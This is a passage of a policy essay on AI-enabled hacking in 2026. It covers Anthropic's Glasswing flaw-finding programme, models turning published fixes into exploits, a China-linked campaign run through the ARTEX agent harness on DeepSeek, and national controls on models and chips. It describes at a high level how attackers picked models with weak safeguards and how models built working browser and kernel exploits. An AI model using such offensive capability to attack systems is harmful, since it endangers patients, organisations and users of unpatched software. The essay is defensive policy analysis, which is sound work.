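A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos, quoted by Vicens in Reuters on May 20, described the same bottleneck. The researcher said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years, and that the hard part was validating the flaws, deciding which ones mattered most and fixing them without breaking anything. If that is right, Mythos Preview mainly sped up a step that was already fast.

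Companies fix flaws faster when they own the code they are searching. Glasswing's 50 or so initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, and Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of fixes into one release. But Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so Glasswing's best-known figure counts only the flaws found.

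Defenders could also have done some of this work without a restricted model. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, a tool that ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own code. The restricted models probably help most with flaws that weaker models miss. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google has patched 62 Chrome flaws found by a Claude model that Anthropic has not released. Thirteen of them let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox.

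### What maintainers had fixed after five months

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of reported flaws nearly five months into Glasswing. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but the ledger contained only 2,736 of them and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his count against the ledger.

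Both figures for fixes are below 2 per cent of all findings. That percentage makes the programme look worse than it was, because the findings include minor flaws and false alarms. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries in the ledger, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Claude also tended to overrate severity. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. So Glasswing found fewer dangerous flaws than the totals suggest, and fewer are waiting for a fix.

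Maintainers had released fixes for 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting in the queue, and attackers could find them too.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic withholds details because they would help attackers before users have installed the fixes. This is a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but it doesn't explain why the dashboard and the ledger give different counts of the flaws maintainers have fixed.

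### How much exposure a delay removes

After a fix ships, the value of the remaining delay depends on how quickly people install it. Suppose a fix is ready on the first day of the delay, and the time each machine takes to install it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. The share of machines still exposed after D days is then

exp(−D/60).

The share of machines still unprotected is exp(−0.3), or about 74 per cent, after 18 days, the length of the restrictions in June. It falls to about 9 per cent after 143 days, the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. On these assumptions, a delay of under three weeks achieves little, while one of nearly five months gives defenders time to protect most machines.

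The 60-day mean is an assumption, and real times vary widely. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of a company's enrolled devices, and that businesses typically take many weeks or months to deal with a vulnerability.

The exponential formula also assumes that a machine that has gone 100 days without the update is as likely to install it tomorrow as one that was first offered it today. In practice, some organisations are slow every time. If half of all machines take 10 days on average to update and the other half take 110, the overall mean is still 60 days, but 14 per cent of machines remain exposed after 143 days instead of 9 per cent, nearly all of them in the slow half.

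A bigger problem is that new flaws keep appearing, so the fixes don't all ship on the first day. If they ship at a steady rate throughout the delay, the average share of machines exposed at the end is

(60/D) × (1 − exp(−D/60)).

This gives 38 per cent after 143 days, because users have had little time to install the latest fixes.

| Assumption | Exposed after 18 days | Exposed after 143 days |
|---|---|---|
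| Fix ready on day one, mean 60 days | 74% | 9% |
| Same, but half the machines have a mean of 10 days and half 110 | 51% | 14% |
| Fixes ship steadily during the delay, mean 60 days | 86% | 38% |
| Fix ready on day one, mean one year | 95% | 68% |

The length of the delay depends on the skill. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, tests in June by the security company Semgrep put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting certain flaws. That was about 70 days after Anthropic's announcement, and the first formula leaves 31 per cent of machines exposed at that point. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 from an index of hacking tests. A delay that long would leave only 3 to 5 per cent exposed.

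The calculation fails if the control also takes the model away from defenders, as the June order did. The 74 per cent figure may hold for fixes that have already shipped, since people can still install them. But defenders can no longer use the model to find new flaws, so fewer new fixes ship during the delay.

Even a small share can mean a lot of machines. If software has 200 million users, 9 per cent is 18 million people.

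### Attacks built from published fixes

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was. The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and being installed on users' machines, is therefore more dangerous than the time before anyone knew about the flaw. Turning a fix into an attack used to require scarce expertise and often took weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

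Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it produced working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release these fixes to users after making them public. The test ran the engine separately from the rest of the browser, so an attacker would still have needed a way past the browser's other protections. Mythos Preview also exploited eight of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, at an average cost of about $2,000.

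In October, researchers at Epoch AI tested complete attacks using GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A person who opened the attacker's web page could have lost files and saved passwords without clicking on anything.

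According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the six releases were all the versions current between September 17 and October 26, so the researchers did not pick the easy ones. That makes the result much stronger than a single success. The model worked without further help after its first instruction. The Russian-language report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* says each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop.

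The researchers spent about $100,000 attempting a similar attack on Chrome and failed. That is a hundred times the cost of a successful attack on Firefox. The failure doesn't prove that Chrome is safe, since a better model might succeed.

Each Firefox attack relied on both published fixes and a flaw that nobody had made public. GLM-5.3 rediscovered that flaw every time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, after the researchers reported it. Closing the patch gap would have kept the attacks from using the published fixes, but not the undisclosed flaw.

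Firefox is a favourable case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically. Mozilla had also moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If every fix waits for the next release, that change reduces the average wait from about 15 days to 3.5. GLM-5.3, however, needed at most two days. More frequent releases leave attackers less time to use an exploit, but a fix published days before its release can still give them a head start.

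These experiments also show a limit to what a delay can achieve. Once attackers have a model like GLM-5.3, they may be able to turn a new fix into an exploit within two days, when, by the formula above, 97 per cent of machines are still exposed. The delay protects people against flaws whose fixes they installed before it ended, but does much less for flaws that maintainers fix later. Many of Glasswing's findings fall into the second group, since fewer than a tenth had reached maintainers when Garrity checked, around the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

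### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been a disaster

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the danger had been exaggerated. He wrote that if someone had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which had reached the same level of ability, had been available for over a month with little public sign of harm.

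He was arguing against predictions like that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Several months of experience with an open model is a reasonable test of such a prediction, but GLM-5.3 is an imperfect stand-in for Mythos. It came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of exploit building but was further behind in Irregular's tests of longer attacks. A month may also be too short a trial.

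The timing matters more because defenders had spent nearly five months working with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared. An open release in April would have given attackers the ability before any of that work was done. The calm after August could therefore mean the delay worked.

The weight of this objection depends on what defenders fixed in those months. In open-source software, they fixed only a small part of what Anthropic had found, so the software that GLM-5.3's users could attack in September had changed little since April. For that software, the calm counts in Lambert's favour. Defenders fixed far more in browsers and the large vendors' products, so we can't infer from a quiet September what an open release in April would have done to those.

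By the end of October, a surge in disclosures of critical flaws had become known as "Black October". The flaws included a pair called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a software-development platform. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to his claim on October 30. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes software companies would have to make. He also gave more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

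Black October is better evidence that AI finds flaws than that it causes harm. The security company Hacktron reports in *php2shell* that a skilled researcher found PHP2Shell with GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and worked with the maintainers to get it fixed. The flaw was in PHP, the language behind roughly 69 per cent of websites whose server language is identifiable. Hacktron adds that almost every recent high-profile exploit came from researchers with access to frontier models. We would expect disclosures to rise if giving defenders early access works, but the rise also gives attackers many more published fixes to study.

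The feared mass attacks had not happened by October 26. Attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers, and one researcher saw successful attacks on decoy machines, but neither of the two PHP2Shell flaws was in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Such exchanges suffered large thefts long before these models existed, so this case is poor evidence about AI unless investigators find that the thieves used AI.

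Hacktron offers two explanations for the lack of mass attacks. One is that stolen data is hard to turn into money and criminals risk prison. If so, delaying their access to the best models may change little. The other is that open models still aren't good enough, in which case a delay could help defenders. Hacktron gave five models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different system. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over six. The three open models failed. GLM-5.3 ran for more than 20 hours, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made less progress than it did.

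The test covered one target, and GLM-5.3's success against six Firefox releases shows that its failure here doesn't generalise to every kind of attack. But the test suggests that in late October the vetted models could still do useful work that the open ones couldn't, and that the delay was not yet over for that kind of work.

### Attacks with DeepSeek

Attackers were meanwhile using AI at scale, but not the models at the centre of the 2026 restrictions. On October 29 CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Vapor Panda used a harness called ARTEX, running mainly on a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 US organisations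 in fields such as defence and semiconductors.

CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of its targets, including intrusions that the company inferred with only moderate confidence. The company confirmed that the attackers had gone on to install a backdoor and explore the network at nine organisations.

AI's clearest contribution was speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person typing commands usually manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A human operator was still giving instructions in Chinese, according to records CrowdStrike recovered. Vapor Panda had been attacking governments and energy companies since 2021, so AI did not create the threat, but it probably let the group attack many more targets at once. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* relays CrowdStrike's view that ARTEX will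 let small teams scale up this way.

The harness may matter as much as the model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX divides an intrusion among several agents, which share a record of what they have found. ARTEX was open source until its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, and copies still circulate. Google's researchers had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use it since late August.

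Restricting Anthropic's models could not have stopped this campaign, which used another developer's model. The campaign is also weak evidence of what attackers would do with a model at the level of Mythos Preview. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed only as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks. Vapor Panda may have used a later model, but its success suggests that attackers can do a lot of damage with models behind the frontier.

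The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found a similar pattern. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software. They favoured DeepSeek because it was cheap and had few safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving the stronger Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. So attackers may take up a new ability well after a capable open model appears, which gives defenders some extra time without any government having to impose a delay.

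TeamT5's Charles Li said hackers badly wanted Western models but found their safeguards much harder to bypass. This is some evidence that access controls push attackers towards weaker tools. The controls didn't stop everyone, since TeamT5 also found a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inside a Taiwanese company's network.

It is unclear how much of the recent rise in attacks is due to the newest open models. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. But ARTEX was spreading at the same time, and CrowdStrike counts only the attacks it can see. AI-assisted attacks were also growing before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike (2026) had already reported an 89 per cent increase in February.

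### Organisations that patch slowly

Even a delay of several months is short for an organisation that takes a year to install a fix. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which often run on fixed maintenance schedules or on built-in software that only the manufacturer can change. A hospital can't restart a scanner in the middle of an examination, and a faulty update could harm patients sooner than a hacker would. Hacktron similarly expects some systems to stay vulnerable to PHP2Shell for months or years because they depend on old software, can't go offline or lack staff.

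In 2017, WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files, disrupted hospitals across England. It struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. If machines took 60 days on average to get the fix, 37 per cent would still have been exposed at that point.

These organisations gain more from protections that don't depend on a patch arriving in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication, and detailed activity logs so that defenders can detect intruders. Organisations can use a delay to put these protections in place even if they can't update every machine.

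AISI's hardened test network had many protections of this kind, and OpenAI's newest models still broke in. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features, and Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result did not prove a model could evade a capable security team. A 15-hour intrusion gives such a team time to notice and respond. Many small hospitals and local councils have no such team, and a few extra months will not give them one unless somebody pays for it.

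## Controls that cover more than one developer

Restricting Anthropic's Mythos Preview delayed attackers only until another developer offered a similar model, which took 143 days if OpenAI's safeguards held and 16 if they didn't. A rule could instead apply to every model that reaches a given level of hacking ability, regardless of developer. In April, such a rule would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which would have avoided the complaints in June that the government had singled out one company.

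A rule that covers more than one developer has to reach the relevant developers, and officials need a way to tell when a model has crossed the rule's threshold. The rule also has to keep working as training gets cheaper, without hindering defenders more than attackers. The rules that governments wrote or proposed in 2026 are weakest on open-weight models.

### The American testing framework

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

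This trigger depends on what a model can do, so it could apply to a small model that hacks unusually well. Keeping the benchmark secret also stops developers from training a model to look good or bad on it. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA holds every company to the same standard, which is what members of Congress wanted to know about the June restrictions on Anthropic.

Taking part is voluntary, and the details are left to a separate framework. The administration finalised it in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this did not describe the contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition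 of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it made public. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the big companies could prepare for rules that smaller ones hadn't seen.

The June order doesn't mention open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) quotes three unnamed people who said the framework exempts them. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) also relies on unnamed people, who said that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would be tested. These are probably models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not from SpaceX or Meta. No official text confirms any of this.

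If the reports are right, the framework would have covered GPT-5.5 but exempted all American open-weight models, regardless of their hacking ability. The exemption was easier to defend when officials briefed the companies on August 4, because open models were still clearly behind. Ten days later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. The American government can't make Z.ai submit a model for testing, but it could ask Nvidia, which publishes open models in the United States, to submit one.

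Another problem with a trigger tied to the state of the art is that it rises as the best models improve. A model that reaches the level of Mythos Preview in 2027 may be far enough behind the best models to escape testing, although it could do just as much damage to a hospital that hasn't updated its software. A fixed capability threshold would cover that model, but it would also cover more developers every year.

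Thirty days gives defenders little time. If machines take 60 days on average to install a fix, about 61 per cent are still exposed after 30 days, even if the fix ships on the first day. The order's other provisions may do more. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to validate flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the distribution of fixes. Glasswing's reports piled up at these stages, so the clearinghouse could help a lot if it has enough reviewers. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

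The government's civilian testers are poorly equipped for this work. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The trigger could still work because the NSA makes the formal decision, but the public would have very little evidence of how well it works.

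On September 29 the president and six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more developers than the testing framework reportedly covers. But the accord is mostly about keeping models from hacking systems on their own, and it sets no level of ability at which a company must restrict its customers.

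### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union has firmer legal powers. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

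The Act applies to models that developers place on the European market, wherever they trained them. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. On paper, the Commission can therefore act against both Anthropic and Moonshot.

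The AI Office will find it harder to act in time. It took the first step on August 29, when it sent legally binding requests for information about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office may evaluate the model itself. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. This process could easily take longer than the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* reports that the unit that does the evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is enough to study a few models closely, but not every new one, because developers release them every week or two.

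A withdrawal would also affect defenders and attackers unequally. If the Commission took a hosted model off the European market, a German hospital would lose it, while a criminal outside Europe could keep using it. If a developer has already published the weights, the Commission can stop European companies from offering the model, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The power is therefore most useful before release, while the developer still wants permission to sell in Europe and hasn't published the weights.

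### China's draft export ban

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the proposal, Announcement No. 48, would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and helps it evade detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI tools for finding vulnerabilities would need a licence.

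The ban was still a proposal when Akin wrote on November 20, five days after the deadline for comments. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that one part of it has been in force since October 16. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. The ministry learns about exports through registration but doesn't necessarily stop them.

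Separating malicious code from vulnerability discovery is a sensible way to try to protect defensive work, but the distinction is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that does both. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software had the same difficulty because it covered systems "specially designed" for hacking. By comparison, the draft's ban on exporting gain-of-function techniques, which give a microbe new or stronger abilities, concerns a recognisable kind of laboratory work that people rarely do by accident.

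General-purpose models come under a different entry. The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that passes any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) checked the tests against existing models:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, no released Chinese model had reached this by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
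- The model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- The model is "world-leading", meaning in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, safety or number of calls. The draft doesn't say whose ranking counts.

No model from Z.ai or DeepSeek meets either numerical test. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and the DeepSeek model that Vapor Panda used would therefore need licences as large models only if the ministry considered them world-leading. A lab can also keep its next model slightly under two trillion parameters. A weak model, however, could need a licence just because many people use it.

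Even if a model passes a test, its treatment depends on how it leaves the country. The Commerce Ministry answered questions about this when it published the draft, and the technology site IT之家 reprinted the answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How foreign users get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
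| As a lighter version running on their own device | Outside the controls |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On somebody else's servers abroad | Licence |
| As newly published open-source technology | Licence, which can be automatic |
| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry uses "automatic" to mean that an export can essentially go ahead as soon as the company reports it, so the draft puts few obstacles in the way of publishing weights. It might even speed up publication for a while, because ChinaTalk points out that labs have a reason to release large models before the final rule arrives. The exemption for public technology also covers the banned AI items. ARTEX, the attack harness that Vapor Panda used, was open source until October, so the ban may not apply to it.

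Officials gave security as the reason. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a spokesperson who warned that such technologies could threaten "the shared security of humanity" in the hands of non-state actors or malicious entities. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and those on cyber tools to protect state security. Charles Li of TeamT5, quoted by Ding and Anderson, thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. If Beijing's motive is to protect a commercial advantage, it may loosen the controls when wide adoption of Chinese models looks more valuable, even though the models would be no less dangerous.

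The draft may already have had some effect, since it came shortly before several Chinese labs released models with reduced hacking ability. But it did not require them to reduce it, and an export rule would not stop a lab from supplying a stronger version to users inside China.

### Whether two national rules amount to joint control

Two countries can delay the spread of a capability without an agreement between them. Suppose American developers would publish open-weight equivalents of a restricted model at a rate of 0.5 a year, and Chinese developers at 1.5 a year. Under the constant-rate model described earlier, the first equivalent would appear after six months on average. The average wait would rise to eight months if the United States stopped its developers completely, to 9.6 months if China instead halved its developers' rate, and to 16 months if both countries acted. The two restrictions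 together would add ten months, whereas the American one alone would add two and the Chinese one alone 3.6.

Each country's restriction is more effective when the other has one too, even if the two governments don't coordinate, but both have to block the same way of obtaining a model. The American framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and the Chinese draft offers them automatic licences. As things stand, someone who wants an unrestricted hacking model can wait for a lab in either country to publish one, and neither rule would delay that release much.

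Export controls also leave each country's own hackers with access to its models. The China-linked group Vapor Panda would presumably keep its access to Chinese models under a Chinese export ban. The United States likewise reserved Mythos 5 for approved organisations while it was worried about foreigners. Stronger joint control would need a common threshold, a way for each side to check the other's labs, and an agreed response when a lab crosses the threshold. Checking would be the hardest part. Inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material, but a lab could show them one version of a model and keep a better one on another server.

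KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported that the two governments were making progress on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Such notices could keep one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But they would come after an incident and wouldn't limit what either side builds or publishes.

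Cooperation between allies has become harder in one respect. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, although AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. A delay of a few weeks is reasonable for that purpose, but a common standard needs independent testers who have seen all the leading models. If close allies can't arrange this, inspections between the United States and China seem a long way off.

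### Chips and training compute

Controls on computing power avoid some of these problems by restricting what developers need for training. Advanced chips are physical objects, so officials can count them as they cross a border, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A few companies also dominate the supply of these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

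The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, though it has since loosened some of the limits on chips. A chip rule applies to every developer in the target country, including those that publish their weights and those not yet known. It probably slows them down. ChinaTalk describes China as constrained in computing power compared with the United States, and estimates for China's largest models support this. Smugglers can get around the rule, as can developers who rent chips in a third country.

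The trouble is that the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as developers find better training methods. If it falls by a factor *g* each year and the price of computing stays the same, a training run that costs *C* today will cost

C / gᵗ

after *t* years. Take an illustrative run of $500 million. At *g* = 3, the same result costs 500/27, or about $18.5 million, after three years. At *g* = 6 it costs 500/216, or about $2.3 million.

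| Annual factor *g* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until under $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | $278 million | $154 million | $86 million | 6.7 |
| 3 | $167 million | $56 million | $18.5 million | 3.6 |
| 6 | $83 million | $14 million | $2.3 million | 2.2 |

Nobody knows *g* precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which gives a *g* of 2.8. The 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that *g* was about 4. So 3 is close to a central estimate, and 6 is high but possible.

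These figures describe language models in general, and Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so the cost of hacking ability could fall at a different rate. Reinforcement learning on exercises that a computer can check might make the cost of building exploits fall much faster than the cost of predicting text, but long attacks on defended networks may still need very large models. Distillation would lower the cost further for a follower. Chips also get cheaper for the same performance, so the cost in dollars falls faster than the amount of computing does. However, the formula leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

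Falling requirements are a particular problem for rules with a fixed compute threshold. At *g* = 3, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both the European and Chinese thresholds. To keep covering the same ability, a government would have to lower its threshold every year and supervise more and more developers. Capable models already seem to be falling below fixed thresholds. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with well under 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold used in President Biden's 2023 order and still used in California's AI safety law.

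*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that when a better training method halves the computing needed for an existing ability, more developers can reach it, but those with the most chips can use the same method to go further. They will therefore usually discover a dangerous new ability first. This is a good argument for using chip controls to preserve a lead, during which defenders can use the best models before anyone else has them, but it offers no way to keep the older ability scarce.

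Controls on large training clusters place little burden on ordinary defenders, because scanning a program for flaws takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. For the same reason, they do little to stop an attacker who downloads a finished model. AgentFlow searched Chrome for flaws with 192 processors, and a rule strict enough to prevent that would also cover many universities and small companies.

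### Non-proliferation or adaptation

There is a longer-running argument about how far to take such controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends a non-proliferation policy, borrowing from the handling of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, labs would protect their weights from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. For rivalry between the great powers, the paper relies on deterrence, in which a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect others to sabotage its projects.

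The policy is aimed at rogue actors, so its supporters have a strong reply to the objection that China will build these models anyway. Beijing doesn't want terrorists to have them either, and it cites this as a reason for its draft export ban. A terrorist group can't pay for a $500 million training run, but it might be able to pay for a $2.3 million one, and it pays nothing for the training of an open-weight model.

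Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues against this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Once an ability appears at the frontier, there is a period before it becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". She wants governments to use that period to prepare. As costs fall, preventing the ability from spreading would require controlling ever more people and computers, which she regards as unrealistic and authoritarian. In the table above, the cost of the run falls below $10 million within two to seven years, depending on *g*. By then a government would have to watch thousands of companies and universities instead of a handful of labs.

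*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, divides the preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For hacking, the police could make attacks riskier for the people who order them, software companies could fix flaws and detect intruders sooner, and a hospital could keep backups that let it reopen within a day. Bernardi and colleagues present these measures as a complement to controls on the models, and argue that they become more important as the number of developers grows and controls get harder to apply.

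Non-proliferation advocates' best reply is that people adapt slowly and unevenly, as Glasswing's backlog of unfixed flaws shows. Some harms also cannot be undone. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than installing a software update. The case for restricting knowledge and materials is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

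Toner's side can answer that slow adaptation is a reason to fund adaptation. A control that gives a hospital without a security team four more months achieves very little, while paying for a team would help against every later model. The two approaches are also partly complementary, because defenders have longer to adapt if labs protect their weights and governments restrict chips. The two sides disagree most over measures that gain time by taking tools away from the people who are supposed to be adapting. Restricting open weights is the clearest example.

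Defenders use open models for good reasons. A bank or a defence contractor can run one on its own machines without sending confidential code to another company. An independent researcher who can't qualify for OpenAI's or Anthropic's upper tiers can use one for work that the public versions of those companies' models refuse. Users also can't lose access overnight because of a government letter, as Fable 5's customers did in June. Open models have also led to real fixes, including Mozilla's repair of the Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 rediscovered.

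Restricting open weights would also reduce competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, which pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. It also describes Chinese labs as the global default for open models and cites tests in which their models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. If only the United States restricted open weights, users around the world would probably depend even more on Chinese models. The paper proposes giving American labs an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the labs would publish capable open models on a regular schedule.

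Attackers benefit from the same freedoms. The Manhattan Institute partly accepts this objection, and its proposal would have labs publish a model only after it passed an independent risk evaluation. It also concedes that the range between models too weak to compete and models too dangerous to publish may be narrow. Removing hacking material before publication, as Moonshot and Tencent did, might widen that range. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk.

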